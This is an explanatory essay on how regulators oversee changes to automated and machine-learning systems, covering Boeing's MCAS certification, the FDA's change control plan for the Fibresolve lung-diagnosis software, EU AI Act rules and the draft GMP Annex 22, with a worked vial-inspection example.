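Within hours of the approval on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which had been a fair description of the first version. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

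Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the manual short. It had designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous model could switch to it after a computer-based course, with no simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

| Group | What it knew about MCAS | What it did not know or examine |
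|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | The new limits; some had asked about the single sensor | How pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | That he was approving a redesign | That MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| FAA certification engineers | That MCAS existed, from descriptions spread over several documents | Its inputs and the limits of its power |
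| FAA board that set pilot training | Limited information | The full effect of the redesign, and what a failure would demand of a crew |
| Airline pilots | Generally nothing | That it existed |

Human factors specialists, who study how people use and misunderstand equipment, are missing from the table. Boeing never marked MCAS as needing their attention, so nobody designed a test of how crews would interact with it. The FAA employed very few such specialists.

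The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments and gone to "disconnected groups". The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special paper on this new use of the stabiliser. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The FAA had 88 such papers on the MAX, and none was about MCAS.

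### The assumption about pilots

Boeing took its four-second figure from FAA guidance for test flights. To imitate a normal delay, the test pilot typically allows one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to deal with it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these times. It cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected.

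On the accident flights, the pilots also had to deal with several warnings. The faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced false readings of speed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined the combined effect of these warnings. Boeing had expected a false MCAS activation to look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault that pilots train for and that normally occurs without them.

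Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six later versions of an internal document but never told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

In June 2016 Boeing's experts discussed almost exactly what later happened. A test pilot had reported that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. One engineer asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down. Another engineer conceded that a pilot trying to counteract MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety matter. Participants at a review meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign. Boeing later explained that its technical experts and pilots had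 relied on their "collective expertise" in judging that a crew could manage the problem with familiar techniques.

Boeing brought together specialists from different fields, and they asked the right question. But they answered it by assuming, as the safety assessment had, that pilots would contain a fault in MCAS, which Boeing had just removed from the pilots' manual. A better test would have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, told them nothing about MCAS, and given them a false sensor reading with all its alarms.

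Their confidence had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. But it was a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, who recognised the problem and told the others to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it. Maintenance and reporting also played a part in the accident, and a better review of MCAS was not the only thing that could have prevented it.

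### Delegated certification

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve evidence for a new airliner on its behalf, rather than checking every calculation itself. These employees remain on the company's payroll. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way, and there is a good argument for it, since a Boeing engineer may know more about the 737's tail than anyone in government. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

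The regulator had too few people. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It had at first retained approval of two safety assessments covering MCAS. In December it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other, which needed corrections, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX in March.

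Boeing employees who act for the FAA are not independent reviewers, because Boeing decides their pay and careers. The international team found signs of "undue pressure" on them. They had to try to resolve questions inside Boeing before going to the FAA's experts. In December 2015, one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Neither the employee nor Boeing passed the concern on to the FAA, and again no rule required it. Another such employee approved the 2013 plan to present MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim.

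Ending delegation would not remove commercial pressure from the regulator's own decisions. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of some lightning protection from the wings of its 787 airliner. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Managers are entitled to overrule their specialists and may sometimes be right to. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff in which 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

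### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new, that they had reported that it was extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the enlarged version work during test flights. The committee accepted that the FAA had received some of this information. The dispute is about whether anyone at the FAA could have understood the whole change from it. Observers on a test flight in which MCAS works properly do not see how it responds to a faulty sensor.

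Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. That is a reasonable principle for a manual, but someone had to judge correctly whether pilots would ever need to recognise MCAS. Another Boeing executive acknowledged in 2019 that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it.

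The FAA said Boeing had followed the rules. After the Lion Air crash, the agency reviewed the certification in a draft report it never completed, and found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for modified aircraft, but concluded that the procedure was inadequate for software that links several systems.

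### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA had an independent team of safety, systems and flight test experts evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In a summary of its own review, the FAA (2022) lists the original system's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as three separate safety issues. The new software compares both sensors, acts once per event, and always leaves the pilot able to counter it with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

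The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions answer particular failures in the approval of MCAS:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.
- A manufacturer that modifies an existing airliner must assess the effect of each significant change on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and must update the assessment after later significant changes.
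- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

The second provision would have covered the 2016 redesign if the FAA had classed it as significant. The FAA still makes that decision, and can only make it well if it hears about the change. Delegated employees have also been only partly protected. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

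### Europe's proposals for machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for aviation systems that learn from data. It published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA expects the proposed requirements to maintain aviation's current level of safety. They cover AI that assists a person and AI that works with a person in a team, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says they also include human oversight and safety assurance throughout a system's life, so a developer's duties continue after the first approval.

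The treatment of changes builds on an earlier EASA concept paper, which gave guidance for the same two levels of machine learning. That guidance covers only models that are frozen when the authority approves them, not models that keep learning in flight. A retrained model is therefore a new version, and the developer has to control and record it along with its data. Under the guidance, a developer should also carry out an impact assessment before reusing a trained model in a new application. The assessment has to compare the intended behaviour and operating conditions of the old and new uses. Boeing did not make this comparison adequately when it extended MCAS from high-speed to low-speed flight.

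EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit these general requirements into the rules for each branch of aviation. For aircraft, those rules already divide changes into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability and operation. An approved design company can classify and approve minor changes itself. Retrained models are hard to classify because their average performance can stay the same while they make new errors. A company that wrongly classified a retrained model as a minor change could release it without EASA examining it.

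## A lung diagnosis model updated under a plan approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical AI can get permission for an update before the update exists. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and describes how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release each listed update without applying again.

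IMVARIA, a California company, has published test results for one such update. Its software, Fibresolve, analyses chest CT scans and reports either that a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, or that the result is inconclusive. Lung specialists use it before they decide on invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. They have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, some of which need quite different treatment. The FDA warned in its review of the first version, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, that a false alarm could lead doctors to withhold a medicine that would have cured the real disease, and that the patient could die.

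### What the plan contains

Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. Under that law, a change needs no further application if it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law-firm summary of the August version by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lists the same parts of a plan, rule on deviations and six worked examples as the December 2024 version.

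Without a PCCP, the manufacturer of most devices must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in what the device is for. These changes meet the FDA's threshold for a significant update. A PCCP covers only these changes, because manufacturers can already make smaller ones if they keep a record.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | Public summary of Fibresolve's plan |
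|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | New model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the CT scan |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with acceptance criteria | The same statistical standards as for the original device, and performance at least "non-inferior"; no figures |
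| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all together, and how the tests control the risks | Better performance, set against a possible loss of performance; the same risk for all three changes |

The manufacturer must state in the description of modifications whether software or a person will carry out each update, whether all customers will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The description might include retraining on new data, accepting scans from another make of machine, or improving results for one group of patients the model is already approved for, but it cannot include a change of intended use.

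The FDA wants these descriptions to be specific, but the summary it published when it cleared Fibresolve's plan is loose (FDA, 2025). The summary allows IMVARIA to change the model's architecture as computer science advances, with no stated limit on how different the new model may be. The full plan is not public and may be narrower.

The modification protocol commits the manufacturer to acceptance criteria before it has a new version to test. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against gradual decline, since five updates that each lose two points of accuracy might look tolerable individually but would lower accuracy by ten points in total. If a version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test only if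 an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The manufacturer writes the impact assessment before anyone has trained the new model, much earlier than in ordinary change management. The assessment can therefore note that extra inputs might reduce accuracy, but the tests in the protocol have to detect whether the new model has begun to miss a particular kind of patient.

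### When an update needs a new application

For each update, the manufacturer has to check whether the plan lists the change and whether the company developed and tested it exactly as the protocol prescribes. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the update and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they will usually require a new application.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples. In one, a company follows its protocol to retrain an intensive care monitor to detect more crises as they begin, and finds that the new model can also predict them. The company must apply again before claiming that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer for each case). It must also apply again, even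 though the plan lists the change.

A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer does not have to make an update that the plan permits, and may submit it for ordinary review instead.

The FDA's letter to IMVARIA is slightly narrower than the guidance. It requires a new application if a deviation from the plan changes the intended use in a major way or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company still has to judge whether a deviation is significant, much as Boeing had to judge whether extending MCAS to low speeds needed a new assessment. The FDA strongly encourages manufacturers to consult it when they believe a deviation is minor.

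### Who approves each update

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer approves the updates made under it. In its letter, the FDA reminded IMVARIA that manufacturers must review and approve changes to a device's design and record those approvals, whether or not the agency reviews the change. They do this within their quality system, the documented procedures by which a company designs, makes and checks its products. If IMVARIA later applies for something outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

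As at Boeing, company employees make the decision, but the FDA has seen the pass mark in advance and nobody at the company can lower it without a new application. How well this protects patients depends on how good the pass mark is.

The FDA does not specify who inside the company should sign off. Its guidance includes questions that require clinical knowledge, such as which clinical considerations led to the acceptance criteria and which groups of patients are at high risk. Where clinicians' opinions serve as the right answer, the FDA also asks how many clinicians took part and what their qualifications were. But a company can answer all of these questions while writing the plan and then approve an update years later without consulting a clinician.

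General quality rules cover part of this. Until February 2026, the US regulation required every formal design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the work under review. The FDA then replaced most of that regulation with an international standard, ISO 13485. The standard requires design reviews to include representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists, but it does not explicitly require an uninvolved reviewer.

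International principles of good practice call for expertise but do not specify who should approve an update either. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published ten principles for machine learning. The first is that developers should understand the device's purpose and draw on several disciplines throughout its life. It builds on a 2021 principle from the American, Canadian and British regulators that developers should understand how a model will fit into clinical work and what risks it poses to patients. Another covers monitoring models in use and managing the risks of retraining. A company could follow all ten while its clinicians only advise, as OpenAI's do.

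### The evidence behind the first version

IMVARIA's pass mark for version 2 depended on how version 1 had performed, and the FDA had doubts about that evidence.

The company had tested version 1 on 300 patients from a research collection, 83 of whom had IPF. The software detected 34 of the 83, a sensitivity of 41 per cent. It correctly gave a negative result for 188 of the 217 patients without IPF, a specificity of 87 per cent. Five lung specialists and radiologists, working from charts and scans without biopsy results, had a sensitivity of 13 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent.

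IMVARIA had set two goals: a sensitivity no worse than the panel's and a specificity above 80 per cent. The software met both, but the FDA disagreed with the choice of goals. A program can always detect more cases by flagging more patients, but this lowers its specificity. The panel was cautious about diagnosing IPF, so its sensitivity was easy to match. The goals did not require the software to match the panel's specificity of 96 per cent, which it could not do.

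The FDA was also concerned that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, since equipment and diagnostic practice had changed. It authorised the software only for scans with slices no more than 3 millimetres thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. In this group sensitivity was 55 per cent and specificity 82 per cent, though the true specificity could plausibly have been as low as 73 per cent. The FDA concluded that the software offered "a small probable benefit" and that the uncertainty was high. It authorised the software in 2024 on condition that IMVARIA study its performance on modern scans. The FDA also relied on specialists, who discuss such cases as a group, to catch false alarms.

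### What version 2 changed

The FDA cleared the change control plan on 7 November 2025. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's records point to the later date. The agency's review of version 1 does not mention a plan, and its 2025 summary calls the plan an update to the original device.

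Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. It combines the old image model with a vision transformer, a type of model that divides the scan into patches and relates each patch to all the others. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as version 1.

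The company then ran version 2 on the 300 patients from the original test. The brackets in the table contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% (31.0 to 51.7) | 44.6% (34.4 to 55.3) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% (81.5 to 90.5) | 88.0% (83.0 to 91.7) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
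| Sensitivity, 137 approved-type scans | 55.0% (39.8 to 69.3) | 57.5% (42.2 to 71.5) | +2.5 |
| Specificity, 137 approved-type scans | 82.5% (73.7 to 88.8) | 84.5% (76.0 to 90.4) | +2.0 |

Both intervals for the difference include zero, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement, no change or a slight decline. Version 2 detected only three more IPF patients (37 rather than 34) and raised only three fewer false alarms (26 rather than 29).

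The published figures are detailed enough to work out the negative flips. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 had a net gain of six correct answers, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The company calculated the intervals for the difference by repeatedly resampling the same patients, so an interval can reach below zero only if at least one patient in the group got a worse answer from version 2. The intervals for patients with IPF and for those without it both reach below zero, so one new error was a missed case of IPF and the other was a false alarm. Version 2 kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct answers, or 99 per cent, by the compatibility measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed.

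That is a good result, but by the same arithmetic, both new errors were among the 137 patients with scans of the approved type. A lung specialist reviewing the update would want to see those two cases, but the published results do not describe them.

IPF is hardest to detect on a scan when it is mild or early. A specialist would also notice that the update did not improve detection among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75 per cent of the expected value. Both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of the IPF cases in this group.

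A review should also cover the problems that the new inputs can cause. In version 2, unlike version 1, a badly performed breathing test can affect the result. A doctor who reads "suggestive of IPF" and then considers the patient's age and lung capacity may also count that evidence twice, because the software has already used it. The plan partly addresses this, since the software is supposed to display which inputs contributed to the result. A doctor who takes part in these case discussions is more likely than an engineer to notice the double counting.

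### How large a loss the test allowed

IMVARIA had to show only that any loss in sensitivity or specificity with version 2 was smaller than ten percentage points. This is called a non-inferiority test with a ten-point margin. A version passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above −10. The lower ends were −1.2 for sensitivity and −0.5 for specificity, so version 2 would have passed even with a two-point margin.

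Ten points is still a large margin for this device. Version 1 detected about 41 of every 100 IPF patients, so a version that detected 31 would detect about a quarter fewer. A ten-point fall in specificity would raise false alarms from about 13 to 23 for every 100 patients without IPF.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the margin came from the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which for sensitivity was 31.0 per cent, exactly ten points below the measured 41.0. This reasoning is purely statistical. Smaller studies produce wider intervals, so if IMVARIA had tested version 1 on fewer patients, the same reasoning would have allowed version 2 a larger drop in performance. It also does not fit specificity, where the interval began only about five points below the measured value. A clinical margin would be based on how many more missed or wrong diagnoses doctors would accept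 in return for the benefits of an update.

A second requirement, that version 2 meet the same minimum standards as the original device, offered more protection. The study tested for a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. With only 83 IPF patients, a version has to detect about 33 of them to show at the usual level of statistical confidence that its sensitivity is above 30 per cent. A version that detected two fewer than version 1 would have failed. The requirement was this strict because the sample was small. In a very large test, a model with a true sensitivity of 32 per cent could pass both requirements.

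Version 2 met both minimums on the full 300 patients. On the type of scan it is approved for, its specificity could plausibly be as low as 76 per cent, so the study does not establish that it exceeds 80 per cent on those scans. The FDA had criticised IMVARIA's original goals, but the plan the agency cleared in 2025 applies the original statistical standards to new versions.

### The same patients and the company's own study

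There are good reasons to test an update on the original patients. When both versions analyse the same scans, differences between patients cancel out and a small change in performance is easier to detect. The diagnoses in this group are also unusually reliable, because doctors had lung tissue from surgery for 94.7 per cent of the patients. IPF is uncommon, and the FDA has acknowledged that new data on it are difficult to collect.

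But a test becomes less informative each time a developer uses it. IMVARIA kept these patients out of the training data, but it already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and that knowledge can influence the design of the next version. Also, if a company tried ten equally good models on the same patients, the best would probably look like an improvement by luck alone. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single planned modification, so there is no sign that this happened with version 2. But the plan allows further versions, and the FDA's guidance includes a question for companies that reuse test data about how they will prevent such bias.

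Reusing the patients also preserves the weaknesses of the original sample. The scans are now between 8 and 21 years old, more than half are of a type for which the software is not approved, and 86 per cent of the patients were White. The study is fair evidence that version 2 performs about as well as version 1 on these scans, but it cannot settle the FDA's earlier question about how well either version works on modern scans. The study that the FDA required after launch could do so, and its patients would also be better for testing version 3. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not an independent validation.

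The people who evaluated the update were not independent of it either. One of them, Joshua Reicher, is a physician and, according to the FDA's clearance, IMVARIA's chief executive. The reported figures are consistent with one another, and the study reports that the improvements were not statistically significant. Its conclusion that the extra inputs enhanced performance therefore goes further than the results allow. IMVARIA has not published the model's full design or the results for each patient, though the authors offer the patient results on reasonable request. The paper does not identify who at the company approved version 2.

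### Few plans, and incomplete public records

Most manufacturers of medical AI do not have such a plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They see this as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and believe that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

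The plans may still be a good idea despite the low number. The FDA completed its guidance only in December 2024, two years into the three-year period. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models, and others may make only small updates that need no application. Companies also have to know in advance what they will want to change, which is difficult when model designs develop quickly. The study counted plans, not updates, so it does not show how often manufacturers have used the plans.

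The public records have gaps. Dabek and colleagues checked whether they described four elements of each plan.

| Element | Share of plans with public information |
|---|---|
| List of permitted changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

So for more than a quarter of the plans, a hospital that looked up the device would find at least one element missing. Even when an element is included, its description can lack detail. The FDA's summary for Fibresolve covers the permitted changes, the type of test and the expected impact, but the ten-point margin appears only in the company's later study.

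Among the plans that explained how users would learn of an update, 70 per cent used changes to the labelling or instructions, according to Eglovitch. Only 33 per cent used notices in the software, which are closer to the on-screen banner that Ferrario and Hatherley recommend. Doctors rarely have a reason to reread the instructions for a tool they use every week, so many could miss a change unless their hospital has its own procedure for approving new versions.

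### The European Union's test for a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For most medical AI, this involves a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means that the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and that it either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose.

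The act has a separate exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. This wording fits continuous learning better than it fits Fibresolve, whose engineers trained a new version and then released it. A manufacturer in IMVARIA's position would probably have to rely on the act's general definition of the term, which already excludes planned changes.

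Under both the American and European rules, an outside body examines the planned changes once and the company then carries them out. The FDA is much more specific about what a plan should contain, including what the company should do when a new version fails its test. The AI Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Timing may matter more in Europe because the European rule, read literally, covers only changes that the provider planned at the initial assessment. IMVARIA added its plan after Fibresolve had been authorised.

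The AI Act does not specify who should approve an update either. Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for managing modifications and must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but they can decide whether a clinician has to approve a new version.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. As adopted, the act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 August 2028 at the latest. European device law already requires a notified body to approve any change to a higher-risk device that could affect its safety or performance.

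The Commission proposed a broader reform of medical device law in December 2025. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could introduce comparable requirements through device law. Manufacturers could also agree a change control plan with their notified body, similar to the FDA's existing arrangement.

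## Drug manufacturing, where a process expert sets the pass mark

American and European rules for medical devices let a company choose who approves an update and don't require a clinician to take part. The EU's draft rules on AI in drug factories give domain experts a larger role by requiring someone who knows the manufacturing process to define the acceptance criteria a model must meet.

The draft would add Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug makers follow to keep every batch safe and of the intended quality. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of national drug inspectorates, and the consultation opened on 7 July 2025. The annex would also affect factories outside Europe that export to the EU, because they must meet EU standards (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to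 Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects defective vials is a typical case. The model must be static (it does not learn while in use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

### What the draft assigns, and to whom

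The draft's term for the domain expert is "process subject matter expert". This person is responsible for adequately describing the model's intended use, including the common and rare variations in the data it will receive, and for defining the acceptance criteria, which may differ between subgroups of cases. The expert also helps develop the test plan. The company should approve the description, the criteria and the plan before testing begins.

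The draft gives no specific task to data scientists or to quality assurance, the department that checks whether production follows the rules. It lists both among the people who should cooperate closely, from the choice of algorithm through to daily operation, with "defined responsibilities" that the company has to work out.

| Item | Who is responsible for the content | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
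| Description of intended use | Process expert | Not specified |
| Acceptance criteria | Process expert | Not specified |
| Test plan | Not specified; process expert takes part | Not specified |
| Test results, including a review of the features behind the model's decisions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Decision not to retest after a change | Not specified | Not specified |
| Release of a new version | No separate step | Not specified |

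Some readers have assumed answers that the draft doesn't give. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari writes that the process expert "sets and approves" the acceptance criteria. But the draft makes the expert responsible only for defining them, so a factory could have its head of production approve them and still comply with the wording.

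The omission may be deliberate. The annex supplements existing rules on computerised systems, and drug companies already have quality systems that name approvers for most documents. EU law also requires a Qualified Person, a specially licensed employee, to certify each batch before sale. But that person judges one batch at a time, and a faulty inspection model could affect hundreds before anyone notices.

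Under the draft, employees who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. In a company too small to separate these roles, they should do so only alongside a colleague who has never had access. But the draft does not require the process expert to be independent of production, so an engineer whose bonus depends on output could set the limit on missed defects.

A company may still be able to use a model that fails its acceptance criteria, but it should document, investigate and "fully justify" the failure. Under the FDA's stricter guidance on change control plans, manufacturers should not release a version that fails.

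### When a change calls for a new test

Before a model goes into operation, the company should put the model, the system that contains it and the whole manufacturing process under change control. It should then document every change to any of them and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. It should fully justify any decision not to retest.

The clause also covers the physical objects the model examines. If a factory starts buying vials from another glassmaker, it has to consider whether the camera model still works on the new glass, even though the software hasn't changed.

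Bhandari describes an unchanged model that made errors when it was used in new conditions. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read reports of deviations, which are departures from the approved process, and proposed how serious each one was. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. Months later, a review grouped the results by site and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had been trained on deviations from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave low scores to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. Bhandari does not name the company or give numbers, but the case is a good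 argument for evaluating a new location as an update.

Requiring a company to justify a decision helps only if the person reading the justification can judge it. Boeing had a reason for not reassessing MCAS at low speed, but it was wrong. Kevin O'Donnell, a senior inspector at Ireland's medicines regulator, expects that drug companies will have to revise their change management systems for AI. In *Innovating Regulation*, a summary of a regulators' panel in April 2026, Potter reports O'Donnell saying that updating AI is not a simple risk assessment exercise. O'Donnell pointed to an international guideline under which the formality of an assessment should depend on the uncertainty, importance and complexity of the decision.

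### A retrained model for inspecting vials

In an invented example, a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug, and an AI model uses camera images to reject the defective ones. Customers have complained about scuffed caps, so the supplier retrains the model on new images, many of them showing caps.

The process expert first sorts the defects by how dangerous they are. Bacteria can enter through a crack or past a badly seated stopper, and a glass particle can end up in a patient's bloodstream. A scuffed cap is a harmless cosmetic defect. The expert therefore requires the model to detect at least 99 per cent of each of the three dangerous kinds of defect and at least 95 per cent of scuffed caps.

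If each batch of 100,000 vials contains 20 cracked ones, a model that detects 99 per cent of cracks misses an average of one cracked vial in every five batches, while a model that detects 96 per cent misses an average of four.

The draft asks for enough test data in every subgroup to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence", without giving a figure. Suppose the factory wants 95 per cent confidence. A model that detects exactly 99 per cent of cracks has a 0.99 chance of catching any one cracked vial, so its chance of catching n of them without a miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The factory needs enough vials to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

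0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The smallest whole number is 299, so the factory needs to test about 300 cracked vials, and the model must catch them all. The factory needs another 300 vials with glass particles and 300 with bad stoppers. If it tested only 100 cracked vials and the model caught them all, it could be confident only that the model detects at least about 97 per cent of cracked vials.

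The factory runs the old and new models on 3,000 defective vials.

| Defect | Vials tested | Old model missed | New model missed | New model's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 300 | 0 | 12 | 96.0% |
| Glass particles | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Badly seated stoppers | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Scuffed caps | 2,100 | 45 | 6 | 99.7% |
| All defects | 3,000 | 45 | 18 | 99.4% |

The updated model now misses one cracked vial in 25. The update still looks like a success on the pooled score because scuffed caps make up 70 per cent of the sample. Pooled detection has risen from 98.5 to 99.4 per cent, and a sample of 3,000 is large enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the pooled rate is above 99 per cent.

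The expert also needs a limit on false alarms, which involves a compromise. Throwing away good vials is expensive, and it can harm patients if the drug is scarce.

Under another clause, the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the factory has to know how well that process worked. Drapeau doubts that many do, because most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they are automating. The draft also does not specify whether a retrained model should be compared with the original process or with the previous model. If human inspectors used to catch 90 per cent of cracked vials, the new model's 96 per cent is better than their rate but worse than the old model's. The FDA, by contrast, asks for comparisons with both the original and the most recent version.

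A test that allows no misses is hard to pass. A model that detects 99.5 per cent of cracks, which exceeds the requirement, has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 300 out of 300. The expert could allow one miss, but the factory would then need 473 cracked vials for the same confidence. A team under pressure may instead repeat the test with fresh vials until the model passes. A model that detects exactly 99 per cent of cracks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one such test, but a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The draft requires companies to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times, so an inspector could spot the repetition.

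Finding enough cracked vials is also difficult. At 20 cracked vials a batch, the factory would need 15 batches to collect 300. It generally cannot test the model on the same vials it used for training. The factory could crack some vials on purpose, but someone who has seen real cracks would have to judge whether the artificial ones resemble them. The draft advises against using generative AI to make test data.

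### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

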